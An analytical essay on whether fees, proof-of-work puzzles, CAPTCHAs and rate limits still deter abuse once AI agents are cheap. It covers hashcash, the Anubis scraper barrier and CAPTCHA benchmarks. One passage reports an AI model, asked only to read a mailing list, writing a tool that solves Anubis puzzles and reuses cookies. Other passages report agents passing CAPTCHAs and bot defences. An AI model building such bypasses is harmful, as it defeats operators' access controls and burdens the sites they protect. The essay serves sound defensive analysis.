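# Whether fees, puzzles, deposits and rate limits still deter abuse when AI agents are cheap and numerous

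## How making an action costly deters abuse, and what cheap agents change

Many online services and public offices limit abuse by requiring something from people before accepting an action. A website sets visitors a puzzle, a court charges a filing fee, and a forum makes new members wait before they can post. Such requirements are called friction, and they can involve money, computing, effort, time or a scarce identity. Whether friction still works is now an open question. AI agents are language models that use tools to take actions such as browsing, filling in forms, sending messages or paying. They can do much of the work behind an action for almost nothing, and they can meet some of the other requirements too.

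Someone complaining to a public authority about a refused benefit may need an evening, working alone, to find the rule, work out whether it applies, dig out the old letters and get the wording right. An agent can draft something comparable in about a minute. (Both times are round figures for illustration.) An official still has to read the complaint. If it is fair, the saved evening is a plain gain. But having to do that work also held back people with hopeless or invented complaints, and anyone who might have liked to send a thousand.

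### The deterrence condition

Someone thinking of abusing a system compares what an attempt is likely to bring in with what it costs. Let v be the value of a success, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, c the cost of producing the attempt, and f the friction. Abuse continues while

v·p > c + f

and friction deters it once c + f is larger than v·p.

Suppose a false refund claim brings in $50 and one claim in a hundred gets through, so the expected gain is $0.50 per claim. If a person writes each claim by hand, and the time is worth $20, every attempt loses $19.50 on average, and the refund desk needs no added friction to deter it. If an agent writes the claims for $0.02 each, every attempt earns $0.48 on average, and ten thousand of them earn $4,800. To make the scheme unprofitable again, the friction f must be at least $0.48 per claim.

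*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a proposal for protecting patent offices, courts and journals from AI-assisted submissions, uses a similar condition. The friction is a compulsory wait, and a submitter goes ahead only if the expected payoff exceeds the combined cost of preparing the submission and waiting. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, apply the same reasoning to public services. They add that individuals rarely calculate like this, since stigma and other psychological obstacles also hold people back, and that the model describes whole populations better.

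The value v need not be money, either. A campaigner who wants to jam an agency values the disruption itself highly, and a fifty-cent fee will not deter them.

### Protection that nobody designed

In the refund example, the $20 of writing time was the only protection, and nobody had intended it as one. Naito makes this point about patents and research papers. The effort of drafting kept submissions within what the institutions could review, so they got used to processing everything promptly without ever choosing that as a principle. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in demand on a public service. They found something similar among the more severe cases, such as lawsuits in social courts and objections to property tax valuations. Those services had few structural limits on how much anyone could submit, and the difficulty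 of submitting had kept the volume down instead.

Schmitz and colleagues use a classification from research on public administration to describe what makes dealing with a bureaucracy difficult. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what the rules are and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and deadlines. Psychological costs come from repeated and often unpleasant contact with the bureaucracy. Agents can reduce all three by summarising regulations, drafting and filing the paperwork, and handling the follow-up. People make more requests when the process gets easier, even without AI. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33 percent. That increase was not abuse. The difficulty is that a fall in c makes acting easier for honest and dishonest users alike.

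Agents may also raise the success rate, p, by tailoring each text to its reader and including every relevant document. In the refund example, raising p from one in a hundred to two in a hundred would double the expected gain to $1.00 and increase the friction needed from $0.48 to $0.98. There is little evidence for this effect so far. In the German social courts, one of the services flooded with cases, Schmitz and colleagues report that claimants contest more decisions because contesting has become easy, but found no sign that the claimants' chances had improved.

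Agents also lower f itself when the friction is something machines can produce. Suppose a website sets a puzzle that costs a person $0.50 in time and irritation but costs an agent $0.01 to solve. The puzzle would stop the refund scheme if the schemer had to solve it by hand. With an agent, the schemer pays $0.02 for the text and $0.01 for the puzzle and keeps $0.47, while human visitors still bear the full $0.50. Because the two costs can differ this much, it helps from here on to think of f as two numbers, one for the abuser and one for the honest user.

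### Headroom

A useful friction stops abusers without stopping honest users. It therefore depends on a difference between the two groups, and the natural place to look for one is volume. Headroom is the ratio of the volume at which abuse becomes worthwhile to the volume honest users need.

Besides the cost of each claim, the refund schemer has a fixed outlay, say $480, for software, accounts and a list of targets. With a margin of $0.48 per claim, the scheme breaks even at 1,000 claims. If an honest customer makes five claims a year, the headroom is 200. A limit of fifty claims a year would make the scheme unprofitable, and hardly any honest customer would notice it. A charge of $0.48 per claim would remove the whole margin and cost the honest customer $2.40 a year.

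Cheap agents lower this ratio in two ways. First, if an agent also sets up the operation and the fixed outlay falls to $48, the scheme is profitable from 100 claims onward. Second, honest users start to generate more traffic. Schmitz and colleagues list polling for case updates and continuously scanning for entitlements among the things agents can do for ordinary applicants. If an honest person's agent takes fifty actions where the person used to take five, the ratio falls by a factor of ten. With both changes, the ratio is 2, and almost any limit tight enough to hurt the schemer will also hurt some customers.

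Where a single success is worth a lot, waiting was never much of a deterrent. Naito gives the example of a submission with an expected payoff of 10,000, where waiting costs 30 an hour and the wait doubles because the submission is long and complex. The base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter anyone, which means more than 330 hours of actual waiting, and no office could ask that of the public. Naito concludes that waiting removes schemes that depend on volume, such as mass speculative filings, but only adds an expense to the valuable ones. Proof of work requires a computation that is hard to perform and easy to check. The usual example is Hashcash, an early scheme that attached such a computation to each email. Naito finds the same weakness here, since an amount of computation that legitimate senders can manage may be negligible to an attacker with more computing power.

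### Deterring, slowing down and screening

Friction deters abuse by making an attempt not worth the money or effort it takes. Designers also use friction to slow activity down and to screen users, and a measure that fails at one of these purposes can succeed at another.

Rate limits can slow abuse even when it remains profitable. Someone who expects to gain $10,000 from each submission will make as many as possible, but a limit of two a month holds them to two and gives reviewers time to check them. Naito's proposal relies more on this slowing than on deterrence. Its central element is a cap on the hours that reviewers spend in each period, which holds whatever submitters do. The drawback is a queue, which grows without end if admitted work keeps exceeding the cap. Schmitz and colleagues also note that limiting the number of submissions is unlikely to help an office whose problem is that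 each letter has become far longer.

Screening means getting people to show how much they care. The classic argument comes from Nichols and Zeckhauser's 1982 paper on welfare programmes, *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. A government wants to help people in need but cannot observe need directly, so some applicants will be "impostors". One remedy is an "ordeal", a pure waste of effort or comfort that every applicant must go through. Suppose a payment would give one applicant 100 units of benefit and another only 10. An ordeal that takes 11 units of benefit from each leaves the first with 89 and would leave the second with a loss of 1, so the second does not apply. The government learns who needs the money more without examining anyone. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggest that tedious administrative procedures may work this way.

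They argue that the ordeal sorts people better if it is less burdensome for those who gain more from the benefit. In general, they say, restrictions of this kind must burden impostors substantially more than the people the programme is for.

If both applicants now have an agent that does the paperwork, the burden of the ordeal falls to 0.1 units each. The applicant with 10 units to gain comes out 9.9 ahead and applies, so the office can no longer tell the two apart. No one has cheated or behaved badly. The applicant in real need is 10.9 units better off, because the ordeal was a pure loss to that person, so the disappearance of such friction is not only harmful. But the office has lost information and will have to get it in some other way, probably by using staff time.

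The ordeal argument was contestable even before agents. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues showed in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, because an hour of applying costs a rich person more money but may reduce a poor person's well-being more. They then ran a field experiment across 400 villages in Indonesia. In some villages, households had to travel to an office to apply for aid instead of waiting for an interviewer to visit. Beneficiaries there had 13 percent lower consumption per head than under the usual procedure, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the benefit. A mild ordeal can therefore sort people quite well, but this one required a trip to an office, which software cannot make for anyone.

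### Six things a friction can be paid in

That last detail suggests sorting frictions by the resource each one requires someone to give up, which matters more than the measure's name or the trouble it causes.

| Resource | Example | What changes when agents are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A calculation that the visitor's device must finish before a page loads | Machines supply it directly, and an attacker may have far more of it than a visitor with an old phone |
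| Puzzle-solving | A CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for machines | Once models can pass the test, its cost to an abuser falls with the price of running them |
| Money | A filing fee, or a stamp, meaning a non-refundable price per message | A dollar still costs the agent's owner a dollar |
| Money at risk | A deposit that the sender gets back after good behaviour and forfeits after abuse | The amount holds its value, but someone has to detect the abuse |
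| Identity | An account, a phone number, an official document | Everything depends on how cheaply one party can obtain another one |
| A person's time | Appearing at an office, waiting under supervision | Agents cannot supply it, though their owners can hire people who do |

Machines produce computation and solve puzzles, so f falls along with c when a deterrent relies on either. A fee of $0.48, by contrast, remains $0.48 in the deterrence condition however cheap inference becomes. Naito objects to fees for exceptional submissions because submitters' wealth differs by orders of magnitude, so a fee high enough to matter to a rich firm would exclude many others. Naito's alternative is to require the verified time of an identified person for each such submission, since everybody has the same number of hours in a day. A firm can hire people to wait, but a hundred submissions then cost a hundred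 times as much as one. Naito does not recommend this in its present form, because it would weigh heavily on disabled applicants and on those in remote regions or poor countries.

In practice, measures against abuse often require more than one resource. A phone number is both a form of identity and a monthly bill, and a CAPTCHA takes a person's time even when its designers meant it to test ability. The mix determines how well a measure works over time, because an abuser will meet the requirement with whichever resource is easiest to supply.

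### How fast inference is getting cheaper

Inference cost, the cost of running a trained model for one task, drives c and also the machine-made part of f. In the most recent estimate, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam of PhD-level science questions, cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents under 18 months later. Earlier estimates varied widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* both estimated a fall of roughly five- to tenfold a year, while a 2025 Epoch analysis cited in *The Price of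 Progress* put the fall in token prices at 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

The 13-fold figure is an average, and the rate varies by subject and over time. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The fall is steepest just after models first reach a level of performance, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reported that costs on the FrontierMath benchmark changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

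The average customer's bill does not shrink at that rate either. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a capability-adjusted price index from 21,024 list prices. The adjusted price per token, the word fragment by which providers bill, fell only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall at all from January to July 2026. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, though Zhu says they cannot test Epoch's result either. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance.

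The second measure seems the better guide to abuse, because someone who sends out false refund claims needs text of only modest, fixed quality and will buy it wherever it is cheapest. But the number should be lower for two reasons. First, models have been able to write a passable complaint for years, so the relevant rate is probably nearer to 4.7-fold than to 13-fold. Second, an exam question is a short job, while an agent that has to log in, navigate a portal, fail and try again runs up costs that exam scores don't reflect.

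The exact value of c, the agent's cost per claim, matters surprisingly little. If it drops 13-fold, from $0.02 to $0.0015, the friction needed to stop the refund scheme rises from $0.48 to just under $0.50. The large drop, from $20 to $0.02, has already happened. Further drops mainly add abuse that wasn't worthwhile before, with expected gains of a cent or less per attempt. They also allow more agents to run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of the world's capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year.

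When abusers must pay for inference to get past a barrier, how fast that cost falls matters a great deal. A task that costs an agent $1.00 today, about twice the $0.48 needed against the refund scheme, would drop below that threshold in three to four months if costs fell 13-fold a year. At 4.7-fold a year, it would take about six months. Even at Zhu's 40 percent a year, it would take around seventeen months, if the decline resumes. The service can keep pace by making the task harder at the same rate, but honest visitors then have to do the harder task too, with the same devices and patience they have now.

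## Computing puzzles: from hashcash for email to proof of work against scrapers

Proof of work began as a remedy for junk email. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer complete a moderately hard calculation before a recipient accepts the message. A few seconds of computing per message would barely be noticed by someone writing to a friend, but would add up for someone writing to a million strangers. Website operators now use the same idea against scrapers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. It has been hard from the start to decide how difficult the calculation should be.

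### How hashcash works

Adam Back devised hashcash independently in 1997. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a number of fixed length that looks random. Changing one character of the text changes the whole number, and the only practical way to get a hash with a particular pattern is to try one text after another. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, describe how a sender does this:

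1. The sender's computer builds a string from the recipient's address, the date and time, and a counter.
2. It hashes the string and looks at the result in binary. If the first k bits are all zero, the puzzle is solved.
3. If not, it changes the counter and tries again.
4. The recipient's computer hashes the finished string once. It also checks that the address is right, the date is recent and the same string has not arrived before.

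Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a single try succeeds with probability 1/2^k and the sender needs about 2^k tries on average. With k = 20, the sender computes roughly a million hashes and the recipient computes one. Raising k by one doubles the sender's work and leaves the recipient's unchanged. Because the address is part of the string, a spammer cannot use one solution for a whole mailing.

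Slow computers take much longer than fast ones to solve the same puzzle. Laurie and Clayton mention work that would take 10 seconds on a fast desktop machine of 2004 and an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, an early handheld computer. In 2003 Abadi and colleagues proposed memory-bound puzzles, which make a computer fetch values from all over a large block of memory, because memory speeds vary much less than processor speeds. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor developed puzzles of this type that took the slowest machines only four times as long as the fastest.

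### How hard the puzzle would have to be

Laurie and Clayton looked for a value of k that would stop spam without hindering legitimate senders. They first estimated how much legitimate email each computer sent. In mid-2004, people sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day from roughly 260 million computers, or about 100 per computer. About 40 percent of that was mailing-list traffic, which would need an exemption because nobody can solve a separate puzzle for every subscriber. That left an average of 60 emails per computer per day.

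Laurie and Clayton next worked out what a spammer could afford. A $500 computer that lasts a thousand days costs 50 cents a day, or about $1 with electricity and a share of an internet connection. A spammer with a hundred such machines who wants to make $100 a day in profit therefore needs each one to bring in about $2 a day. Advertisers had once paid as much as 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. At the time, about three spam emails in 100,000 led to a sale, so advertisers paying 0.1 cents per email would spend about $33 per sale, less than the $50 a mortgage lead was worth.

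At that price, a machine earns its $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day. To stop it from sending more, the puzzle must take at least 43 seconds per email, since a day has 86,400 seconds. A spammer willing to forgo the wage would break even at 1,000 emails a day, so deterring that spammer would take 86 seconds per email.

A limit of 2,000 is about 33 times the 60 needed. But spammers will buy the fastest hardware for solving puzzles, while other people use the computer they have. Even with the best memory-bound puzzle, that difference cuts the headroom by a factor of four, to about 8, far below the many thousands Laurie and Clayton had hoped for.

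They considered their second calculation more realistic, because spammers often take over other people's computers and pay for neither the hardware nor the electricity. The owner of such a machine may never notice the puzzle-solving if it runs at low priority. If spammers control a million machines, reducing spam to 1 percent of the volume of legitimate email means limiting them to 250 million emails a day, or 250 per machine. Each email must then require 346 seconds of work. The headroom is about 4, and it doesn't need to be divided further to account for hardware, since the stolen machines are a mixture like everyone else's.

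The number of infected machines may have exceeded a million. MyDoom, a virus of that year, infected one in 85 customers at a large British internet provider, equivalent to three million machines worldwide. With three million machines, the limit would drop to 83 emails a day and the puzzle would take 17 minutes.

An average doesn't show how much email the heaviest senders send, so Laurie and Clayton also examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 of that provider's customers.

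| | Spammer buys machines | Spammer steals machines |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a machine may send per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Work per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Headroom | 8 | 4 |
| Honest customers whose daily volume exceeds the headroom | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest senders affected when the limit applies by the hour | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are more troubling because a spammer's machine computes around the clock, while many people switch theirs on, send a batch of messages and switch it off again. At 346 seconds per message, these people could send about ten an hour. Some of their messages would be delayed rather than blocked, since email can wait in an outbox. The data also cover only a single day at one provider. Still, it would be hard to persuade people to accept a scheme that holds up one sender in eight for something as ordinary as email.

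In the first calculation, the puzzle deters the spammer because sending spam costs more than it earns. In the second, the spammer uses stolen machines and has almost no costs, so he will keep sending, and the puzzle only limits how much each machine can send.

### Charging suspects more

Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, accepted nearly all of this but rejected the assumption that everybody must do the same amount of work. Their starting figures differ slightly because they used an earlier version of Laurie and Clayton's paper.

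Under Liu and Camp's scheme, a sender with a clean record spends 10 seconds of computing on each email. New senders spend 350 seconds per email until they have sent several without trouble. If a filter flags an email as spam, the sender's next 14 emails take 350 seconds each. Liu and Camp simulated this with a filter that catches 99 percent of spam and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest email. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email, and honest senders spent 52.

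Honest senders spend an average of five times the basic computing time per email because the filter sometimes flags their mail by mistake. An honest sender gets about 99 emails through at 10 seconds each, then has one flagged and must spend 350 seconds on each of the next 14, or 82 minutes in total, before the requirement drops again. About an eighth of all honest email therefore requires the longer computation. If the filter wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest email instead of 1 percent, the average would be around 154 seconds.

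It is still a real improvement. A computer that runs all day can send about 1,660 emails at 52 seconds each, compared with 250 if everyone has to spend 346 seconds. The scheme also works with a mediocre filter. In another run, where the harder puzzle took 370 seconds, spammers still spent 348 seconds per email on average when the filter caught only 60 percent of their messages, because bulk senders soon get caught again.

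Liu and Camp's scheme gives the abuser a high f in the deterrence condition and the honest user a low one, whereas a uniform puzzle tends to do the reverse. Liu's later journal version, *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, calls this price discrimination. The filter and the sender's record determine the difference, and the puzzle only imposes it. The simulations assume that everyone adopts the system at once. Liu and Camp acknowledge that this is extremely rare, and that comparable schemes, in which strangers must answer a challenge before an email gets through, had not reduced spam worldwide.

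### Anubis

Proof of work for email never caught on. The idea returned in 2025, when the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before loading a website. Iaso wrote it in an afternoon after Amazon's scraper overwhelmed Iaso's personal code server. By July, it had nearly 200,000 downloads, and its users included UNESCO and the software projects GNOME and FFmpeg, according to Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*.

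When a browser requests a page, Anubis first sends it a challenge string and a small JavaScript program. The program searches for a number that, when added to the end of the string, produces a hash starting with four zeros in base 16. Each of those digits represents four bits, so k is 16 and the search takes 65,536 tries on average. The server checks the answer with one hash and gives the browser a cookie that allows access to the site for a week. Visitors see a notice, which Bogdanp quotes in *Understanding Anubis*, with the same justification as hashcash, that the extra load is negligible for one person but adds up for someone scraping on a massive scale.

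The security researcher Tavis Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, calculated how long it would take to solve the puzzles on every website using the Anubis software. The smallest free machine on Google's cloud service computes about two million hashes a second, so it solves a puzzle in about 0.03 seconds. Ormandy used the 11,508 GitHub users who had starred the project as a stand-in for the number of websites using it. The machine would need about six minutes to get a week's access to all of them.

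This assumes that a scraper needs one cookie per site. On the forum Hacker News, a website operator called Symbiote had just found over a million requests from more than 500,000 different network addresses. Another commenter, NobodyNada, pointed out that such a scraper would need 500,000 cookies, which raises the processor time to 4.3 hours for a single site. But Symbiote suspected that the requests came from hacked computers. In that case Laurie and Clayton's second calculation applies, because each hacked machine solves one puzzle and fetches two pages, and the scraper's operator pays nothing for the processor time.

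### The price of a second

In a similar discussion, one participant supposed that the puzzle could cost scrapers 2 cents a page. Another commenter, jsnell, replied that a puzzle that expensive would take about two hours on a server's processor and ten on a phone. The server figure implies a price of one cent per processor-hour, or $0.0000028 per second. At that rate, 4.3 hours of processor time would have cost Symbiote's scraper about four cents.

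Set against the costs of an AI agent, a second of computing is very little:

| Processor time | Cost at one cent an hour | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 seconds | $0.00000009 | One Anubis puzzle on Ormandy's machine |
| 1 second | $0.0000028 | |
| 144 seconds | $0.0004 | The cheapest AI answer to a science exam question in Roodman and Bye's data |
| 2 hours | $0.02 | The agent's cost of writing one false refund claim, in the earlier example |
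| 48 hours | $0.48 | The friction needed to make that refund scheme unprofitable |

A one-second puzzle would add less than 1 percent to the cost of even the cheap exam answer. To stop the refund scheme, each claim would need a puzzle that takes a server two days, and an honest customer's phone would take about ten days to solve it. The price of one cent an hour is a commenter's round figure, but the conclusion holds even at ten cents an hour, when the server would still need almost five hours per claim. By jsnell's estimate, visitors would tolerate perhaps a ten-thousandth of the two-hour puzzle, or about 0.7 seconds of server time.

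Proof of work is also less suited to scraping than it was to spam, because a scraper gets a page every time it solves the puzzle. A commenter called tptacek, discussing flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, noted that such puzzles make sense against password guessing and spam, where an attacker makes huge numbers of attempts for every success. In Laurie and Clayton's figures, a spammer sent about 33,000 emails for each sale, so even a tiny charge per email added up.

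### Why the traffic fell anyway

Operators who install Anubis nevertheless report large effects. At Duke University Libraries, people normally make about one request a second to the online catalogue. During the worst floods, the rate exceeded 40 and the catalogue stopped working. The libraries began introducing Anubis in June 2025, and staff noticed that their sites responded much faster. In a forum thread on *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, an operator of the Finnish publishing platforms Journal.fi and Edition.fi said traffic had fallen by 60 to 70 percent and there had been no reports of blocked readers. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the fall in traffic, since a reader who cannot open an article may go elsewhere without reporting it.

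The cost of the computation can't explain these results. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) estimates that a browser needs about 0.13 seconds to solve the standard puzzle. At that speed, a scraper sending Duke 40 requests a second and solving a new puzzle for every page would need about five processor cores. At one cent per core-hour, those would cost about five cents an hour.

Iaso gave a simpler explanation in a January interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). Iaso had at first believed that the proof of work itself provided the security, but found that any barrier at all stops the less sophisticated scrapers. Most of them do not run JavaScript, so they cannot get past the challenge page. Duke's staff give the same reason. A puzzle that took one hash would stop these scrapers just as well. Techaro, the project behind Anubis, has added a type of challenge that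 needs no JavaScript.

Other scrapers run a real copy of Chrome without a screen, and these can solve the puzzle. According to Iaso, they do not keep cookies, so they have to solve it again for each page. At 0.13 seconds a page, one processor core can fetch at most seven or eight pages a second, and a million pages take 36 core-hours, worth about 36 cents. That will slow a scraper with few machines, but the expense is too small to deter anyone.

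So Anubis works mainly as a test of whether a program behaves like a browser, and Iaso describes it the same way on the blog of the storage company Tigris Data. The test can also block legitimate visitors. Duke warns that people with older browsers, or with JavaScript or cookies switched off, are more likely to be locked out. The project page, Techaro's *Anubis*, calls the program "a bit of a nuclear response" that will block smaller scrapers and possibly useful ones such as the Internet Archive's. Iaso has since made an exception for the Archive.

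### When an agent writes the solver

A proof-of-work barrier against scrapers lasts only as long as their operators don't bother to get past it. Human effort once limited complaints in a similar way, because writing one could take an evening. With AI agents, both tasks take much less effort.

Zakaria was using an AI model to help with a change to Linux and asked it to read a discussion on the developers' mailing list. Anubis protected the archive, so the model wrote a tool that solves the puzzle directly and starts a browser only as a last resort. The tool also stores the cookie, so one solution works for many pages. Zakaria estimates that such a tool needs 1.3 milliseconds for a puzzle that takes a browser 130 milliseconds, while a human visitor waits between one and five seconds, including the time to load and reload the page. Another programmer, semiquaver, spent about ten minutes with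 an AI model on a phone extension that computes over 200 million hashes a second, about 400 times the speed Zakaria assumes for ordinary browser code.

These differences are far larger than the factor of four that memory-bound puzzles achieved. If spammers had had a hundredfold advantage in 2004, Laurie and Clayton's headroom would have dropped from 33 to 0.33, and the puzzle would have stopped the average honest sender before the spammer. In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) list this as the main weakness of proof of work, since anyone with graphics processors or stolen machines can solve the puzzles cheaply in bulk. They propose making agents spend model tokens instead.

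Many agents do not need a special tool to get past these defences. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which six AI agents tried to visit nine test websites and submit a short form. The sites were behind various defences, including Anubis, CAPTCHAs and products from the network company Cloudflare. Some of the agents got past every defence. An agent that controls a complete browser runs the Anubis script exactly as a person's browser would, so a test for browser-like behaviour is unlikely to detect it.

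Fayolle and colleagues could still tell all six agents apart from human visitors by comparing technical details of their connections and browsers. Software meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot. For now, recognising agents seems more promising than making them solve puzzles, and it doesn't slow down visitors' phones.

### Harder puzzles and adjustable ones

In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, Iaso announced that the next version of Anubis will offer a different type of puzzle, the memory-hard argon2id, which should be much harder to speed up with graphics processors or a quickly written solver. Abadi and colleagues proposed the same remedy for email in 2003, also to address unequal hardware. It may shrink the hundredfold gap considerably, but even if every machine solved the puzzle at the same speed, a two-second puzzle would cost a scraper $0.0000056.

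The new puzzles also have to run on whatever devices honest visitors own. They use WebAssembly, a fast format for programs inside browsers, which some people switch off for security. *I hate compilers* describes a substitute in ordinary JavaScript, which will be slower but will eventually finish. The existing script uses only half of a device's processor cores so that phones do not overheat. On one widely sold phone with nine cores, dividing by two produced a fraction that the server could not read, so the phone's owners could not reach the site.

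Anubis also lets administrators weight each request by how suspicious it looks. In Iaso's example, only moderately suspicious requests get the memory-hard puzzle. This is close to what Liu and Camp suggested for email, and it also depends on telling likely abusers from other users before setting the difficulty. It does reduce the time that other people lose. Zakaria calculates that if visitors worldwide solve ten million Anubis puzzles a day and lose two seconds on each, they lose about 230 years of human time every year, though the ten million is a guess.

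Since 2023, the Tor Project, which runs a network for anonymous browsing, has used puzzles that don't require anyone to choose the right difficulty in advance. Websites inside the network cannot see their visitors' addresses, so they cannot block a flood by address. Visitors don't have to solve puzzles while a site has spare capacity. Under heavy load, their software attaches a solved puzzle to each request, and the site serves the requests with the most work behind them first. A visitor who gets no answer can try again with more work. An attacker who wants to keep a thousand requests ahead of that visitor has to match the extra work a thousand times. Someone with enough stolen machines can still do so, but solving the puzzles uses computing capacity that could otherwise have produced more requests. Once the flood ends, visitors no longer have to solve puzzles.

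## Puzzles for people and puzzles for models: CAPTCHAs and reasoning gates

Proof of work is a small burden for a well-equipped abuser because machines are good at computing. A CAPTCHA instead sets a task that machines are supposed to be bad at, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photographs that contain a bus. The search engine AltaVista introduced the first known CAPTCHA in 1997 to stop programs from submitting web addresses in bulk. Spam submissions fell by 95 percent, according to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*.

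A CAPTCHA that programs cannot solve shuts them out completely, but CAPTCHAs have never fully stopped abusers, who can pay people to solve the puzzles.

### What a solved CAPTCHA costs

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, proposed judging CAPTCHAs by comparing the market price of a solution with the value of whatever the puzzle protects. The earliest advertisement they found for a full-time solver dates from 2006 and drew bids of about one cent per puzzle, or $10 per thousand. By 2010, services were selling solutions from $1 per thousand because they had recruited workers in the countries with the lowest wages. Prices then stayed near that level, and Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *How Secure is Your Website?*, found five services charging between $0.40 and $3.99 per thousand, depending on the type of puzzle. One of them paid its workers $1 per thousand image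 puzzles, which is 36 cents an hour if each puzzle takes ten seconds.

A CAPTCHA burdens an ordinary visitor more than an abuser who buys solutions. A visual CAPTCHA takes 9.8 seconds on average, according to a measurement that United Nations University cites, and at $20 an hour that time is worth about 5 cents. The abuser pays $2 per thousand solutions, or 0.2 cents each. In the refund example, stopping the schemer requires an added cost of 48 cents per claim, and a CAPTCHA on every claim would add only 0.2 cents.

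The price of solving CAPTCHAs does matter for spam. Even at $1 per thousand, a CAPTCHA on every message would have used up the 0.1 cents that an email earned in Laurie and Clayton's calculation. The average sender, with 60 emails a day, would also have spent ten minutes a day solving puzzles. Services therefore tend to put the CAPTCHA at registration, where a spammer can spread its cost over every message the account sends. Motoyama and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs are a mild obstacle that makes abuse less profitable, so services need their more intrusive defences less often.

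In 2010, people still did most paid CAPTCHA solving, and Motoyama and colleagues explained why. Software can produce each extra solution for almost nothing, but developing it is expensive. Suppose a program for one type of CAPTCHA costs $10,000 to develop and solves 30 percent of the puzzles, while hired workers cost $0.50 per thousand solutions. The program has to deliver 20 million correct solutions, from more than 65 million attempts, before it costs less than the workers. Websites could change their puzzles long before that. News of a program that solved reCAPTCHA puzzles appeared in December 2009, and by late January reCAPTCHA was using a version that the program could not solve. The operator of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried automation and found it "a big waste of time".

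### What models can solve

That calculation assumes every type of puzzle needs its own program, and that the program is much less accurate than a person. The second assumption failed first. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) found that its program was about as accurate as five services that use people to solve puzzles, and more than 3.5 times as fast. Each service was sent 500 puzzles. Two years later, one of the five services that Jin and colleagues tested advertised fully automated solving. It was the cheapest for every type of puzzle and solved most types more than 80 percent of the time.

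General-purpose models undermine the first assumption too, because the same model can attempt puzzles that nobody has written a program to solve. In May 2025 they were still poor at this. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 20 types of interactive CAPTCHA in a browser. The best agent, using OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40 percent, compared with 93.3 percent for people.

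*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 378 puzzles of 18 types. The best model, GPT-5, solved about 60 percent at the first attempt. On eleven types, the models averaged more than 40 percent. A model that succeeds 40 percent of the time gets through about four times in five if it is allowed three attempts. On six other types, which included placing a dot precisely, clicking icons in the right order and adding up dice, the average stayed below 20 percent. GPT-5 often described the right approach but then gave the wrong coordinates or the wrong sum.

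GPT-5's solutions cost less than 10 cents each for the eleven easier puzzle types and ten to a hundred times as much for the six hard ones. Wang and colleagues put the price of a human solution at 0.5 to 2 cents, well above Jin and colleagues' figures. Hired people may therefore still have been cheaper than a leading model in 2025. United Nations University reached the same conclusion about models that run in the cloud, but noted in mid-2026 that freely downloadable vision models now run on a good laptop, where the only running cost is electricity. If a laptop draws 100 watts and needs 30 seconds per puzzle, a thousand puzzles use about 12 cents' worth of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

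Accuracy also kept rising. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on ten families of CAPTCHA. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90 percent. Its average fell to 79 percent on cluttered pages, and its average on five of the families fell from 98 to 62 percent when the puzzles were made harder. The models tested were from spring 2026, and stronger ones have since come out.

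Designers can still find puzzles that models fail. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, confirmed that leading models solved some older types of CAPTCHA 80 to 100 percent of the time. They then created 27 new types, with elements such as mirrors, shadows, moving shapes and jigsaw pieces to drag into place. People solved 98.8 percent of these, in 31 seconds on average, and the best agent solved 5.9 percent. The gap is partly due to selection, because Liu and colleagues kept only types on which Gemini 3 Flash scored below 30 percent in a trial.

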